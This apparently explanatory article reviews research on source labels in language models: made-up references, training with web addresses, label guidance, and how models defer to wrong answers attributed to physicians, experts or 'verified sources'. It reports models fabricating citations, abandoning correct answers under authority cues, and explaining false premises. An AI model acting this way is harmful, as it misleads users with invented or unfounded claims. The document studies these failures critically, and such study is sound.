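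Models released in 2026 still invent references. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 medical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. Overall, 55.4% of the responses named a paper that the researchers couldn't find in any of four indexes. For the five models from 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer about half the time. When it answered, the rate was 21.3%.

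The task may have been unusually hard, because the references that the researchers removed from 50 of the passages were fabricated, and a suitable real paper may not always exist. But models often got the details wrong even when they named a real paper. Only about half of the references with a working identifier listed the authors correctly. In the rest, the model usually got the first author right and made up the others.

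### Naming a source compared with supplying it

A user who wants an answer based on Wikipedia can put the article itself in the prompt. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested this with claims about sport that were true when the models were trained but had since become outdated. Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims when it had to find the right page among search results, and none when the Wikipedia page was in the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, the number fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, still accepted 8 of 49 with the page in the prompt, down from 16.

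No attribution prompt could have produced these corrections, since the new facts weren't in the training text. Supplying a document also gives the user something to check the answer against, though a citation to that document doesn't prove that the model used it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) changed the facts in the supplied passages so that answers from memory would stand out. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters still cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, even though the cited passage contained a different fact.

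## What changes when source labels are part of the training data?

A prompt such as "according to Wikipedia" relies on associations the model picked up by chance, because developers usually remove a page's web address before training on its text. If they leave the address in, the label always appears with text from its source. Models trained this way have scored slightly higher on exams, and putting a suitable address before the question has raised their scores a little further. A second team only partly reproduced these gains.

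### Training with web addresses

Gao and colleagues trained their models in two stages. For the first 90% of training, each document began with "URL", the domain name of its site and a blank line. The model then learned to predict the document as usual, except that the training procedure ignored its predictions of the label. If c is the label and x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are the tokens of the document, the training procedure reduces the quantity

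loss = −log P(x₁ | c) − log P(x₂ | c, x₁) − … − log P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The model is trained to predict the text given the label, but not the label itself, so it learns to use addresses without learning to write them. In preliminary tests, including the label's tokens in the loss lowered scores slightly.

Gao and colleagues left the addresses off the documents for the last 10% of training, a stage they call the cooldown. Without it, a model depends on its labels. A model trained with an address before every document averaged 50.3% on ten tests when the questions had no addresses, compared with 55.7% for a model trained in the ordinary way. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it scored 37.2%, compared with 64.8% for the ordinary model. With the cooldown, the average on the ten tests rose to 56.7%. Scattering the same share of unlabelled documents throughout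 training worked almost as well, at 56.4%.

### Earlier labels for style and for memory

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues at Salesforce (2019) trained a model on text with a code such as "Reviews" or "Horror" before each passage, mainly to control the topic and style of its output. They then gave the model the opening words "A knife". With the "Reviews" code, it praised a tool that does its job well, and with the "Horror" code, it described a stabbing.

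Some of the training text began with a full web address, and the model learned to use the details in the address. Keskar and colleagues made up three CNN addresses about a US president meeting a British prime minister, identical except for the year. The model wrote about George W. Bush and Tony Blair for 2007, Barack Obama and David Cameron for 2014, and Donald Trump and Theresa May for 2018. So the label changed the text's factual claims as well as its tone. The model wrote what was typical of each address, which was not always true. The first address was dated September 2007, when Gordon Brown had already replaced Blair, and the 2018 article announced the first meeting between Trump and May, who had already met in January 2017.

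Keskar and colleagues also used the model in reverse, to rank the sources most likely to contain a given sentence:

P(source | text) ∝ P(text | source) × P(source)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Keskar and colleagues gave every source the same starting probability. For "Global warming is a lie.", the three highest-ranked sources included both the conspiracy forum and the science forum on Reddit. When they removed the full stop, the conspiracy forum dropped out of the top three. The science forum also ranked in the top three for "Global warming is a real phenomenon", probably because people quote and dispute both claims there. They warn that the ranking doesn't measure truth, and they didn't test whether any source label made answers more accurate.

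Labels in training can also affect how much a model memorises. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on invented biographies containing details such as dates of birth. One eighth of the text consisted of useful biographies, each shown 100 times. The rest was "junk", biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million people, most of whom never appeared. The junk reduced the useful knowledge a model could store per parameter by a factor of up to 20. Showing the useful biographies 300 times instead of 100 still left a threefold loss.

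Allen-Zhu and Li then put one special token before every useful biography. With 100 appearances, the loss shrank to a factor of two, and with 300 it disappeared. The models had no information about what the token meant and learned only through training that the text after it was worth memorising. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that adding Wikipedia's domain name to its articles would work the same way.

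A label in training can therefore help a model learn facts, which a label in a prompt can't do. However, the token marked text that was useful to memorise rather than text that was reliable. The facts in the junk biographies weren't false, but they appeared too rarely to be worth storing.

### Do models trained with addresses know more?

The main model in Gao and colleagues' study had 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 160 billion tokens. Its average score of 56.7% matched that of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens, so the study claims that it needed 33% less data. The table compares the scores, in percent, of models trained with and without addresses on three collections of web text. During testing, the models received five worked examples before each question and no address.

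| Training text and model size | Ten-test average, ordinary → with addresses | TruthfulQA, ordinary → with addresses |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM, 0.6 billion | 51.5 → 51.7 | 39.2 → 37.9 |
| DCLM, 1.6 billion | 55.7 → 56.7 | 35.2 → 38.5 |
| DCLM, 3 billion | 59.2 → 59.8 | 38.1 → 36.4 |
| DCLM, 8 billion (less text) | 57.8 → 58.4 | 35.2 → 35.0 |
| RefinedWeb, 1.6 billion | 53.2 → 54.0 | 36.7 → 38.9 |
| C4, 1.6 billion | 50.5 → 51.6 | 32.0 → 39.5 |

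Gao and colleagues had the resources to train each model only once. To estimate how much the scores vary by chance, they repeated the last tenth of one ordinary run with different text and got averages between 55.5% and 55.7%. This probably understates the variation, because the first nine tenths were the same each time. The average rose in all six comparisons, which is more reassuring. If addresses made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, all six would rise only one time in 64.

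The TruthfulQA results are much less consistent. Scores rose in the three comparisons of models with 1.6 billion parameters and fell in the other three. A higher TruthfulQA score also doesn't necessarily indicate a better model at these sizes. As the ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model was trained on more text, its average across the ten tests rose from 48.7% to 55.7%, but its TruthfulQA score fell from 39.1% to 35.2%. So the study shows a small general improvement, but it doesn't show that models trained with addresses repeat fewer misconceptions.

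Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They compared three kinds of label: the page's full web address, a quality score from 0 to 5, and a description of its topic and format, such as "Health" and "Knowledge Article". They left the label empty for a random 10% of the text instead of saving the unlabelled text for the end of training. The table shows average scores on nine tests, in percent, again without any label in the prompt.

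| Label in training | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Web address and quality score | 45.8 | 46.1 |
| Web address with a cooldown, as in Gao's method | 46.2 | 46.7 |

When given five worked examples, the model trained with web addresses matched the ordinary model's final score after only 60 billion tokens of training, but it had almost no advantage when given no examples.

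Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the gain from Gao's two-stage method. They suggest that the different training text, model or testing software may be responsible. Gao's models also did slightly better with the unlabelled text at the end of training, in a "cooldown", while Fan's did better with it scattered throughout. These differences are about a point or less, and Fan and colleagues do not estimate how much scores vary between training runs, so the disagreement may be partly due to chance.

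The quality score is the most direct label for good text, yet it didn't speed up training, and adding it to the web address removed the address's benefit. One possible reason is that the pages all came from a collection already selected for educational value, so they varied little in quality. Another is that a classifier had calculated the scores from the text itself, so they mostly repeated what the model could infer from the rest of the page. A web address can add information that isn't in the text.

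### What random names reveal

Gao and colleagues tested whether addresses help because a model learns to associate a name like "Wikipedia" with good information. They replaced every domain name with its own random string, so all Wikipedia articles still shared a label, but the label was meaningless. The resulting model averaged 56.7%, the same as with the real names, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on what the names mean.

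So a source label can help during training even if the name means nothing to the model, as long as it marks which documents belong together. Reliability could still matter, because a model could learn from the documents themselves that the group with a certain random label tends to be right.

Another of their tests makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. They had a chat model write a short topic for each document, such as "technology leader biography", and used these topics as labels. The average was 56.6%, again almost the same, even though a topic doesn't indicate whether the writer is reliable. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful groups of documents, or that the labels may simply help it organise what it learns, with no judgement of quality. Their experiments don't distinguish between these hypotheses.

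Group size seems to matter. When the label was only the last part of the domain name, such as "org", the average fell to 56.2%. Group size might also explain why topics helped in Gao's study but not in Fan's. Fan and colleagues sorted all their pages into 576 combinations of topic and format, while Gao's chat model could write a different phrase for every document.

### Why short prompts can suffer

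Fan's models benefited from addresses only when the prompt contained worked examples. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) had already found a similar pattern in artificial text, where they controlled exactly what the labels revealed.

The texts were strings of symbols built according to a grammar, a set of rules for which symbols can be derived from which. Each grammar was defined by five choices, each between two sets of rules, so there were 32 possible grammars. The labels revealed none, one, three or all five of these choices. In the labelled training sets, half of the texts had their labels hidden. The models were then given the beginning of a string, without a label, and had to complete it according to the rules. The table shows the percentage of strings that were valid.

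| Choices revealed by the labels in training | 1 symbol given | 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 81 | 83 | 82 | 83 |
| One | 20 | 80 | 82 | 88 | 86 |
| Three | 0 | 7 | 88 | 88 | 86 |
| Five | 0 | 0 | 74 | 83 | 82 |

Given the first five symbols of each string, a model trained without labels completed 81% of the strings correctly, while the model trained with the most informative labels completed none correctly. When given more symbols, the models trained with labels caught up, and those whose labels had revealed one or three of the choices did slightly better than the model trained without labels.

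Higuchi and colleagues explain this with a version of the mixture formula in which the missing label takes the place of the source. A model that often receives the label in training is trained a lot on continuing text of a known kind, but less on working out the kind from the text. When the prompt is long, the kind is easy to recognise, so this weakness hardly matters. Probes of the models' activations supported this account. After five symbols, the probes could identify the grammar in the model trained without labels, but did no better than chance in the models trained with three or five choices revealed.

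Without a label, all the models predicted the next symbol about equally well when averaged over whole texts, so the usual measure of progress in training would not have revealed the problem. The averages at each position in the text were also almost the same.

Most questions to a chatbot are short and come without worked examples, so this is a potential drawback of training with labels. Fan's results suggest that the drawback is smaller with real text, since the model trained with addresses did no worse than the ordinary one on bare questions. A few English words usually reveal much more about where a text comes from than five abstract symbols do. Users can also avoid the problem by supplying the label, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

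### Putting an address before the question

Conditional inference means supplying a metadata label when the model is in use. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable web address for each of their ten tests. The one for TruthfulQA, for example, contained the words "fact check fun". With five worked examples in the prompt, adding these addresses raised the average score of the model trained with addresses from 56.7% to 57.2%, and that of the ordinary model from 55.7% to 55.8%. The model trained with addresses, when given one in the prompt, therefore scored 1.5 points higher than the ordinary model without one. Two thirds of that advantage came from the training and one third from the address in the prompt.

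These addresses didn't exist, so the model could not have learned what text usually follows them. It could only respond to the words in them or to their resemblance to real addresses. The meaning of a name therefore seems to matter for conditional inference in a way that it doesn't for training, and a model trained with random strings as source labels would presumably gain nothing from the words "fact check" in an address.

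On TruthfulQA, the address raised the score from 38.5% to 40.1% for the model trained with addresses and from 35.2% to 37.1% for the ordinary model. Both gains are within the margin of error, and they are no evidence that training with addresses makes a model better at using an address to avoid misconceptions.

Addresses had a larger effect when there were no worked examples. The table shows how the model trained with addresses scored on four tests, in percent. The two ARC tests consist of school science questions, and OpenBookQA covers elementary science facts.

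| Address in the prompt | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| Fact Monster, a trivia site | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |
| 4chan, an anonymous message board | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |

The Fact Monster address raised the four scores by 3.5 points on average, and the 4chan address lowered them by 1.7. We would expect this order if the address signals reliability. But Fact Monster accounts for most of the difference, and each individual loss with 4chan is small enough to be chance.

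The trivia address may have helped simply by indicating that the text is a quiz, where an answer should come next. Worked examples can also show this format, and with five of them and no address, the same model scored 63.8% on CommonsenseQA, more than it did with the Fact Monster address. Testing whether reliability or format made the difference would require comparing a reliable quiz site with either a quiz site known for wrong answers or a reliable site that has no quizzes. Gao and colleagues tried neither comparison.

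Fan and colleagues found similar gains with five worked examples when they chose labels by hand to match each test. Each model was tested with the kind of label it had been trained on. The average rose from 47.8% to 48.3% with a matching web address, from 46.7% to 47.5% with a matching topic and format, and from 46.6% to 47.0% with "Quality Score: 5". Fan and colleagues didn't try mismatched labels, so part of these gains could come from having any label at all.

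All of these are base models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues didn't study whether the gains last after the models are further trained as assistants.

### Strengthening the label

If a label moves the model in the right direction but not far enough, the program that picks the tokens can exaggerate its effect. Fan and colleagues borrowed a method for this from image generation. At each step, they ran the model with and without the label and combined the two scores for every possible next token:

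guided score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

The number γ (gamma) sets how strongly the label affects the text. At γ = 0 the label has no effect, and at γ = 1 the model conditions on the label as usual. Values above 1 exaggerate the label's effect, and values below 0 push the text away from the label.

The scores are logarithms of probabilities, apart from a constant, so γ acts as an exponent on the factor by which the label changes the odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model must choose between "glass" and "luck" in an answer about broken mirrors. It gives "glass" a probability of 40% without a label and 60% with an encyclopaedia label, so the label multiplies the odds on "glass" by 2.25. At γ = 1.5, the factor becomes 2.25 to the power of 1.5, or about 3.4, and the probability rises to 69%. At γ = 4, the probability reaches 94%. If the label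 had favoured "luck" by the same factor, γ = 4 would have made the wrong answer nearly certain.

In Fan's tests, a strong label could override the facts. In one, a model continued "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" under a label for a personal blog about fashion and beauty. At γ = 1, it wrote that his assassins feared he would threaten their power, then moved on to Roman dress. At γ = 2, the reason it gave was his taste in makeup, and at γ = 4, it was too much jewellery.

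Naming a respectable source didn't prevent such errors. Given the address of a medical news site, a model wrote that Paris was known for the discovery of insulin and X-rays, but insulin was discovered in Toronto and X-rays in Würzburg. The address steered the model toward text that sounded like medical news, whether or not it was true.

Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, grade the quality of continuations of 50 health prompts and 50 history prompts from 1 to 10. They used γ = 1.5, chosen after trying several values. For the model trained with topic and format labels, health texts averaged 8.01 without the label, 8.26 with it and 9.07 with guidance. History texts averaged 5.35, 5.23 and 7.15. Guidance usually helped less on a model trained without labels, but for history texts with "Quality Score: 5", that model got 7.04 with guidance, while the model trained on quality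 scores got 6.45.

These grades combine correctness with coherence, plausibility and relevance, so they don't show how much of the improvement was in accuracy. Exam scores would have been clearer, but the usual way of scoring exams compares the model's probabilities, which guidance distorts. Fan and colleagues considered their models too small to generate written answers instead.

### Can a model learn which sources to believe?

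Labels in training might also affect which claims a model accepts as true. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open base model. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained the model on two kinds of text. Some texts stated who an alias was, for example that "xyz" meant Cleopatra. Others were questions and answers about the person behind an alias, for example that "xyz" was a queen.

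Each statement began with one of two tags, both random strings. Statements with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the unreliable tag always contradicted them. The model could therefore learn that only one tag was useful for predicting the answers.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues then trained the model on statements about new aliases, using both tags but no questions. When they asked about the new aliases, the model's answers matched statements with the reliable tag more often than those with the unreliable tag. For instance, the model was less likely to answer that "qwe" was a scientist if the statement identifying "qwe" as Marie Curie had the unreliable tag. The difference was small but clear across 20 repetitions. It was larger in bigger models and first became noticeable at about one billion parameters.

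The tags seem to have changed how much the model learned from each statement in training. The model probably didn't check the source when it answered, since probes of its activations during a question did not reveal which tag had introduced the alias. It may therefore have no record of the source that a later prompt could get it to use.

One result doesn't fit the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable tag. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on statements with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one. They can't explain this, though it didn't happen when they trained the model on everything at once. They used only artificial data, and "reliable" here means only that a source agrees with the rest of the training text. They warn that a common misunderstanding or conspiracy theory could therefore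 make its sources look reliable.

A further experiment varied how often each tag was right about the statements it marked. When the reliable tag came before as many wrong statements as correct ones, the model relied on whether a statement agreed with the answers in its training text, not on the tags. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed wrong statements with the reliable tag more than correct statements with the unreliable tag, even though the answers contradicted the wrong statements and supported the correct ones.

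## What happens when a trusted label is attached to a wrong claim?

An endorsement label names someone who holds a particular answer, and the model has to weigh that person's opinion against its own answer. *BAIT* (2026), a set of tests about bias in news, defines authority bias as an endorsement that replaces evidence instead of accompanying it, so quoting an expert is not in itself a problem. In one of its examples, a nutrition expert only warns that a new formula is "potentially devastating" for children, which counts as a trigger for bias. It doesn't count when the same expert reports a 12% increase in adverse outcomes among 4,200 people.

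The line "A professor thinks the answer is B" comes with no such figures. But professors are often right, so a sensible reader should give their opinion some weight.

### How far a rational reader should move

Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. A reader who is 90% sure that the answer is no learns that the expert says yes. The expert would say yes with a probability of 0.8 if that were the answer and 0.2 if it weren't, so by Bayes' rule the odds on yes go up fourfold:

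new odds on yes = old odds × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 1/9 × 4 = 4/9

The reader should now be 69% sure of no, which is less than before but still enough to keep that answer. A reader who started out only 60% sure of no should switch, because yes is now 73% likely. If the reader and the expert make their mistakes independently, the reader should adopt the expert's answer only when less than 80% sure of their own.

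Additional experts add evidence only if their mistakes are also independent of each other. If nine such experts all say yes, they multiply the odds of yes by 4⁹, or 262,144, which should persuade even a reader who was 99.9% sure the answer was no. The factor is only 4 if all nine copied their answer from one book.

Someone who is 99% sure of an answer shouldn't abandon it because one expert who is right 80% of the time disagrees. It is also a mistake to reject an answer because a beginner endorses it, unless beginners do worse than chance. But someone who is only 60% sure is right to follow the expert, even though they will then be wrong whenever the expert is. A low score on questions with misleading endorsements therefore doesn't prove bias by itself.

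### Wrong endorsements from four ranks

Mammen and colleagues tested 11 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on algebra problems, law exams and two sets of medical exam questions. In algebra the endorsers ranged from a high-school student to a professor, in law from an undergraduate to a senior legal counsel, and in medicine from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. The table shows some of the results for wrong endorsements. The first column of figures shows percentage accuracy without an endorsement, and the others show the change from that figure in percentage points.

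| Questions and model | No endorsement | Lowest rank | Second | Third | Highest rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (MedQA), DeepSeek-R1 8B | 54.3 | −1.9 | −3.3 | −9.3 | −35.6 |
| Medicine (MedQA), Qwen-2.5-14B | 52.3 | +18.1 | +15.2 | +9.4 | −6.3 |
| Medicine (MedMCQA), Olmo-3.1-32B | 40.9 | −8.4 | −9.8 | −23.0 | −26.3 |
| Law (LEXam), Gemma-3-12B | 46.0 | −14.7 | −25.4 | −21.5 | −39.7 |
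| Algebra (AQuA-RAT), Phi-4-Reasoning | 36.2 | −8.3 | −8.3 | −9.8 | −17.3 |

The highest rank did the most damage in every row, although damage didn't always decrease steadily with rank below that. Since the wording was otherwise the same, the models must have reacted to the title.

The comparison with prompts that had no endorsement is less reliable. Qwen's accuracy rose by 18 points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, but a wrong endorsement can't have improved its medical knowledge. Mammen and colleagues read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters, without letting the model write anything, and the added line may have made Qwen more likely to respond with a suitable letter. Comparing one rank with another avoids this problem. Qwen's accuracy was 24 points lower when a physician endorsed the wrong answer than when a first-year student did, and DeepSeek's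 was 34 points lower.

When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, DeepSeek also became more confident, and the entropy of its answers fell by 0.26. Wrong endorsements from the three lower ranks raised entropy by about 0.1. The 0.26 drop is an average over right and wrong answers, but more than four fifths of DeepSeek's answers were wrong when the physician endorsed a wrong one.

Mammen and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as other models. Their method is a poor test of this because it did not let the reasoning models reason before answering.

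### Was DeepSeek wrong to trust the physician?

When the physician endorsed the correct option, DeepSeek's accuracy rose by 38.1 points, to 92.4%. When the physician endorsed a wrong option, it fell to 18.7%. With a physician who is right 80% of the time, its accuracy would therefore be about 0.8 × 92.4% + 0.2 × 18.7% = 77.7%, compared with 54.3% without an endorsement. Accuracy would improve with any physician who is right more than about 48% of the time. Both estimates assume that the physician's mistakes aren't concentrated in particular kinds of question.

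So DeepSeek's deference to physicians could be reasonable for a model that gets only about half the answers right. To show that it deferred too much, we would need to know whether it gave up answers it had been nearly certain of, and the published averages don't show this. The same applies to algebra, where models changed their answers most. Mammen and colleagues find this notable because algebra is the most objective subject, but several models were close to guessing there, and a model that is guessing should defer to a professor.

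The first-year student label is a clearer case of bias. When the student endorsed the correct answer, DeepSeek's accuracy fell by 12.7 points according to the results table, though the paper's text describes the change as near zero. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell by 8.3 points when the student endorsed the correct answer and rose by 2.4 points when the student endorsed a wrong one. Both models seem to have tended to avoid the answer the student endorsed, which would make sense only if first-year students did worse than chance. Perhaps the models learned this from texts that quote a beginner's answer to correct it.

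Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), two of whom worked on the earlier study, used the medical questions again in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* and told the models to reply with only a letter. Llama-3.1-8B got roughly 60% right without a hint, compared with 31% in the earlier study, which supports the suspicion that the earlier baselines were too low. On questions the models had answered correctly, a wrong hint attributed to a physician left only 15% of Llama's answers correct, 29% of Qwen3-8B's and 34% of Gemma-2-9B's. A wrong hint attributed to a first-year student had almost no effect.

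Letting the models reason did not reliably stop them from accepting wrong claims with trusted labels. In one example, Gemma correctly reasoned that a diabetic patient's urine would be low in bicarbonate, then chose the physician's answer that it would be high. Even a very reliable physician would not justify that choice, because Gemma's reasoning had already ruled it out.

### Experts, friends and other models

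Larger models also distinguish between sources. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on 300 yes-or-no questions from each of BoolQ (reading a passage), StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) and ETHICS (moral judgments). Each prompt included a single answer attributed to one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models. That answer was right about half the time.

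Experts had the most influence, and larger groups had more than smaller ones. When a wrong answer was attributed to nine experts, the models gave that answer 36.5% of the time on BoolQ, 39.0% on StrategyQA and 63.9% on ETHICS. When it was attributed to nine other language models, the rates were 16.0%, 15.5% and 38.7%. Nine friends had about as much influence as nine language models.

These figures overstate the effect of the groups, because a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always matches a wrong group. The models got 10% to 12% of the BoolQ questions wrong without seeing any other opinions. Nine experts therefore raised the error rate on that test by about 25 percentage points, and nine language models raised it by about 5.

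In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers. Bajaj and Tiganj counted how often the tested model changed the answer it had given alone, and in which direction. All figures are percentages.

| Questions | Revised answers, expert against model | Revisions towards the expert | Revised answers, friend against model | Revisions towards the friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
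| BoolQ | 7.1 | 91.2 | 4.1 | 39.8 |
| StrategyQA | 7.1 | 94.7 | 4.0 | 37.9 |
| ETHICS | 12.7 | 81.3 | 9.5 | 27.9 |

The models rarely changed their answers, but when they did, they nearly always chose the expert's answer. When the choice was between a friend's answer and another language model's, they more often chose the language model's.

Llama was the only model whose probabilities were available, so only its shifts can be compared with what the evidence would justify. On BoolQ, when nine experts gave the wrong answer, Llama's odds on that answer rose by a factor of about 2,900 on average. The factor was about 40 for nine language models and 10 for nine friends. If each expert is right 80% of the time, nine independent experts would justify a factor of 262,144, while nine people repeating one source would justify a factor of only 4. Llama's shift toward the experts was smaller than the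 first figure but much larger than the second.

A single wrong expert multiplied the odds by about 20, even though another model contradicted the expert. That would be appropriate for an expert who is right at least 95% of the time. Llama therefore seems to have treated experts as very reliable but far from independent, which is not an absurd view. Bajaj and Tiganj acknowledge that their prompts test how the model reacts to a label and give it no way to learn how reliable the source is. BoolQ is harder to excuse than the others, though, because the model could have checked the claim against the passage.

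### "Verified" answers and newer models

The most recent of these tests, Kumar and Chopra's *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), covered eight models, including three commercial ones from 2026. The models first answered trivia questions in their own words. They then answered the same questions with the added note "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. Seven of the eight, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, each abandoned between 45% and 88% of the answers they had got right. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers.

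In all five open models, a hedged suggestion of a wrong answer changed the fewest answers, and attributing the wrong answer to a verified source changed the most. On most models, a user who claimed to be a domain expert and said they were "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer had less effect than the verified source.

Anyone can label an answer "verified", and nothing in these prompts supported that claim. The word suggests near-certainty, so a reader who believes it should give up any opinion they aren't almost sure of. But suppose that truly verified answers are right 99% of the time, and that a quarter of the notes claiming verification come from someone planting wrong answers. Such a note is then right only 0.75 × 99%, or about 74%, of the time, and a reader who is 80% sure should keep their own answer. A model that reads web pages therefore needs to judge whether the label is genuine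 as well as whether the source it names is reliable.

Other marks of authority have uneven effects. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested seven models and found that adding a citation, real or invented, made them err more often. Invented citations raised the error rate most when attached to true claims, by 3 to 22 points. The prestige of the journal or conference made almost no difference. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026), susceptibility to authority ranged from 17.4% for GPT-5.4 to 49.2% for Llama 3.1. The study attributes the lower figure to more extensive post-training. However, there is no single correct recommendation in this task, so some attention to a paper's standing may be sensible.

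### Reducing the deference from inside the model

If a model has a consistent internal representation of expertise, it should be possible to reduce its influence. To try this, Mammen and colleagues wrote correct answers to the same questions in the style of a professor and in the style of a high-school student, without using any titles. They ran both sets through a model and took the average difference between the activations. When a physician had endorsed a wrong option on medical questions, subtracting this difference brought the model's accuracy back towards its level without an endorsement. Adding the difference made low-ranking endorsers more persuasive.

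This suggests that writing like an expert and being called one have partly similar effects inside the model. It is less clear that the method is a remedy, because a model that ignored physicians altogether would also recover from their wrong endorsements but would lose the benefit of their correct ones.

The later experiments gave different results on how general the signal is. Joswin and colleagues measured how a physician's hint changed the model's activations on each question. When they removed the hint and added that change to the activations for the same question, they reproduced 63% to 82% of the switches to the wrong answer. Adding the average change over all questions reproduced no more than 7%, about the same as adding a random change. They conclude that a simple correction of this kind won't work. But Kumar and Chopra removed an average signal for a verified source from three larger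 open models, and the share of answers that followed a wrong source fell by 65 to 80 percentage points. Neither result refutes the other, because the two teams used different models and questions, intervened at different places in the network, and had different aims: Joswin's team tried to cause the deference, while Kumar and Chopra tried to remove it.

Kumar and Chopra also found that the signals for a source and for a user are partly separate. In Qwen3.5, removing the source signal cut agreement with wrong sources by 70 points but agreement with wrong users by only 17. Removing the user signal cut agreement with wrong sources by 11 points and with wrong users by 42. Training a model not to agree with users when they are wrong may therefore do little to stop it from accepting false claims on a web page.

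### Claims that arrive without a name

The wording of a question can make a model more or less likely to accept a claim, even when the question names no source. Google researchers studied this in *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to measure whether models side with reliable publishers. They collected 20,871 disputed claims that professional fact-checkers had reviewed, such as the claim that scribbling on banknotes makes them invalid. They used the 14,225 with a clear verdict of true or false, and asked models "Is it true that" followed by each claim, without revealing the verdict.

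Because 88% of these claims are false, a model could score well by always answering no. Bashlovkina and colleagues therefore averaged the accuracy on true claims and the accuracy on false ones. The smallest version of PaLM-2, Google's model at the time, scored 51%, about the same as guessing, while a larger one scored 72% and the largest 80%. These scores measure agreement with fact-checkers, who can be wrong, and don't show whether a label would improve that agreement.

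They then changed the wording for the middle-sized model. It accepted 67% of the true claims when the question was neutral, but only 56% when the prompt began "I saw something today that claimed". When it had to explain why a claim was true or write a short article about it, it accepted 97% or 98% of the true claims and more than 80% of the false ones.

The last two prompts ask the model to write a text, not to judge a claim, so it may have followed instructions without treating the claim as true. Its answers about capital cities suggest that it did. The model had correctly named the capitals beforehand, yet when a prompt asked it to explain why a different city was the capital, such as Munich in Germany, it did so in 71% of cases. A user's passing assumption shouldn't outweigh a fact the model had already given correctly, and the user receives a false explanation whether or not the model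 treated the assumption as true.

### What this means for persona prompts

These experiments show that models distinguish a physician from a first-year student, which persona prompts rely on, but not that a model answers better when it plays the physician. DeepSeek gained 38 points from a prompt that contained the correct answer, whereas "You are a physician" contains no answer. For the same reason, the losses from wrong endorsements don't show that an expert role makes a model less accurate.

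The role a model plays may have little effect on how much it trusts others. Kumar and Chopra measured the difference in activations between a model's usual assistant character and other characters it can play. Removing this difference barely changed how often three of the four models they tested followed a wrong source. In the fourth, OLMo-2, it reduced how often the model did so about as much as removing the source signal did. None of these studies combined an expert role with a wrong endorsement. Such a test would show more directly whether a model told that it is a physician rejects another physician's mistake.

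## Why is a source label an indirect way to reach what a model knows?

A user who writes "New York Times" at the top of a prompt hopes for a more accurate answer, but the model receives only a text that contains those words. It infers who probably wrote such a text, and its answer depends on what that writer would probably say. Either step can lead to a wrong answer, even if the model learned the right one in training.

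### Words in a prompt and facts about the world

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model to a program that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training text. People write about events, some of that writing reaches the internet, and developers collect and filter it. The prompt serves as text the camera has already recorded, and the model predicts what the camera would record next.

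They call this an observation conditional, which is a condition on what a text looks like rather than on what is true in the world. A user may want an article that really appears on nytimes.com but can only write "New York Times" in the prompt. That name appears in the newspaper's articles, but also in quotations, summaries, parodies and forgeries.

An example with invented numbers shows what the difference costs. Suppose the newspaper is right about a certain kind of fact 90% of the time, and other texts that carry its name are right 50% of the time. The mixture formula then gives these accuracies:

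| What the model has to go on | Chance that the newspaper wrote the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The words "New York Times" | 50% | 70% |
| A web address that is nearly always genuine | 98% | 89.2% |
| Certainty about the source | 100% | 90% |

A better label for this newspaper can raise accuracy most of the way from 70% to 90%, but not past 90%, because the newspaper itself gets the remaining 10% wrong.

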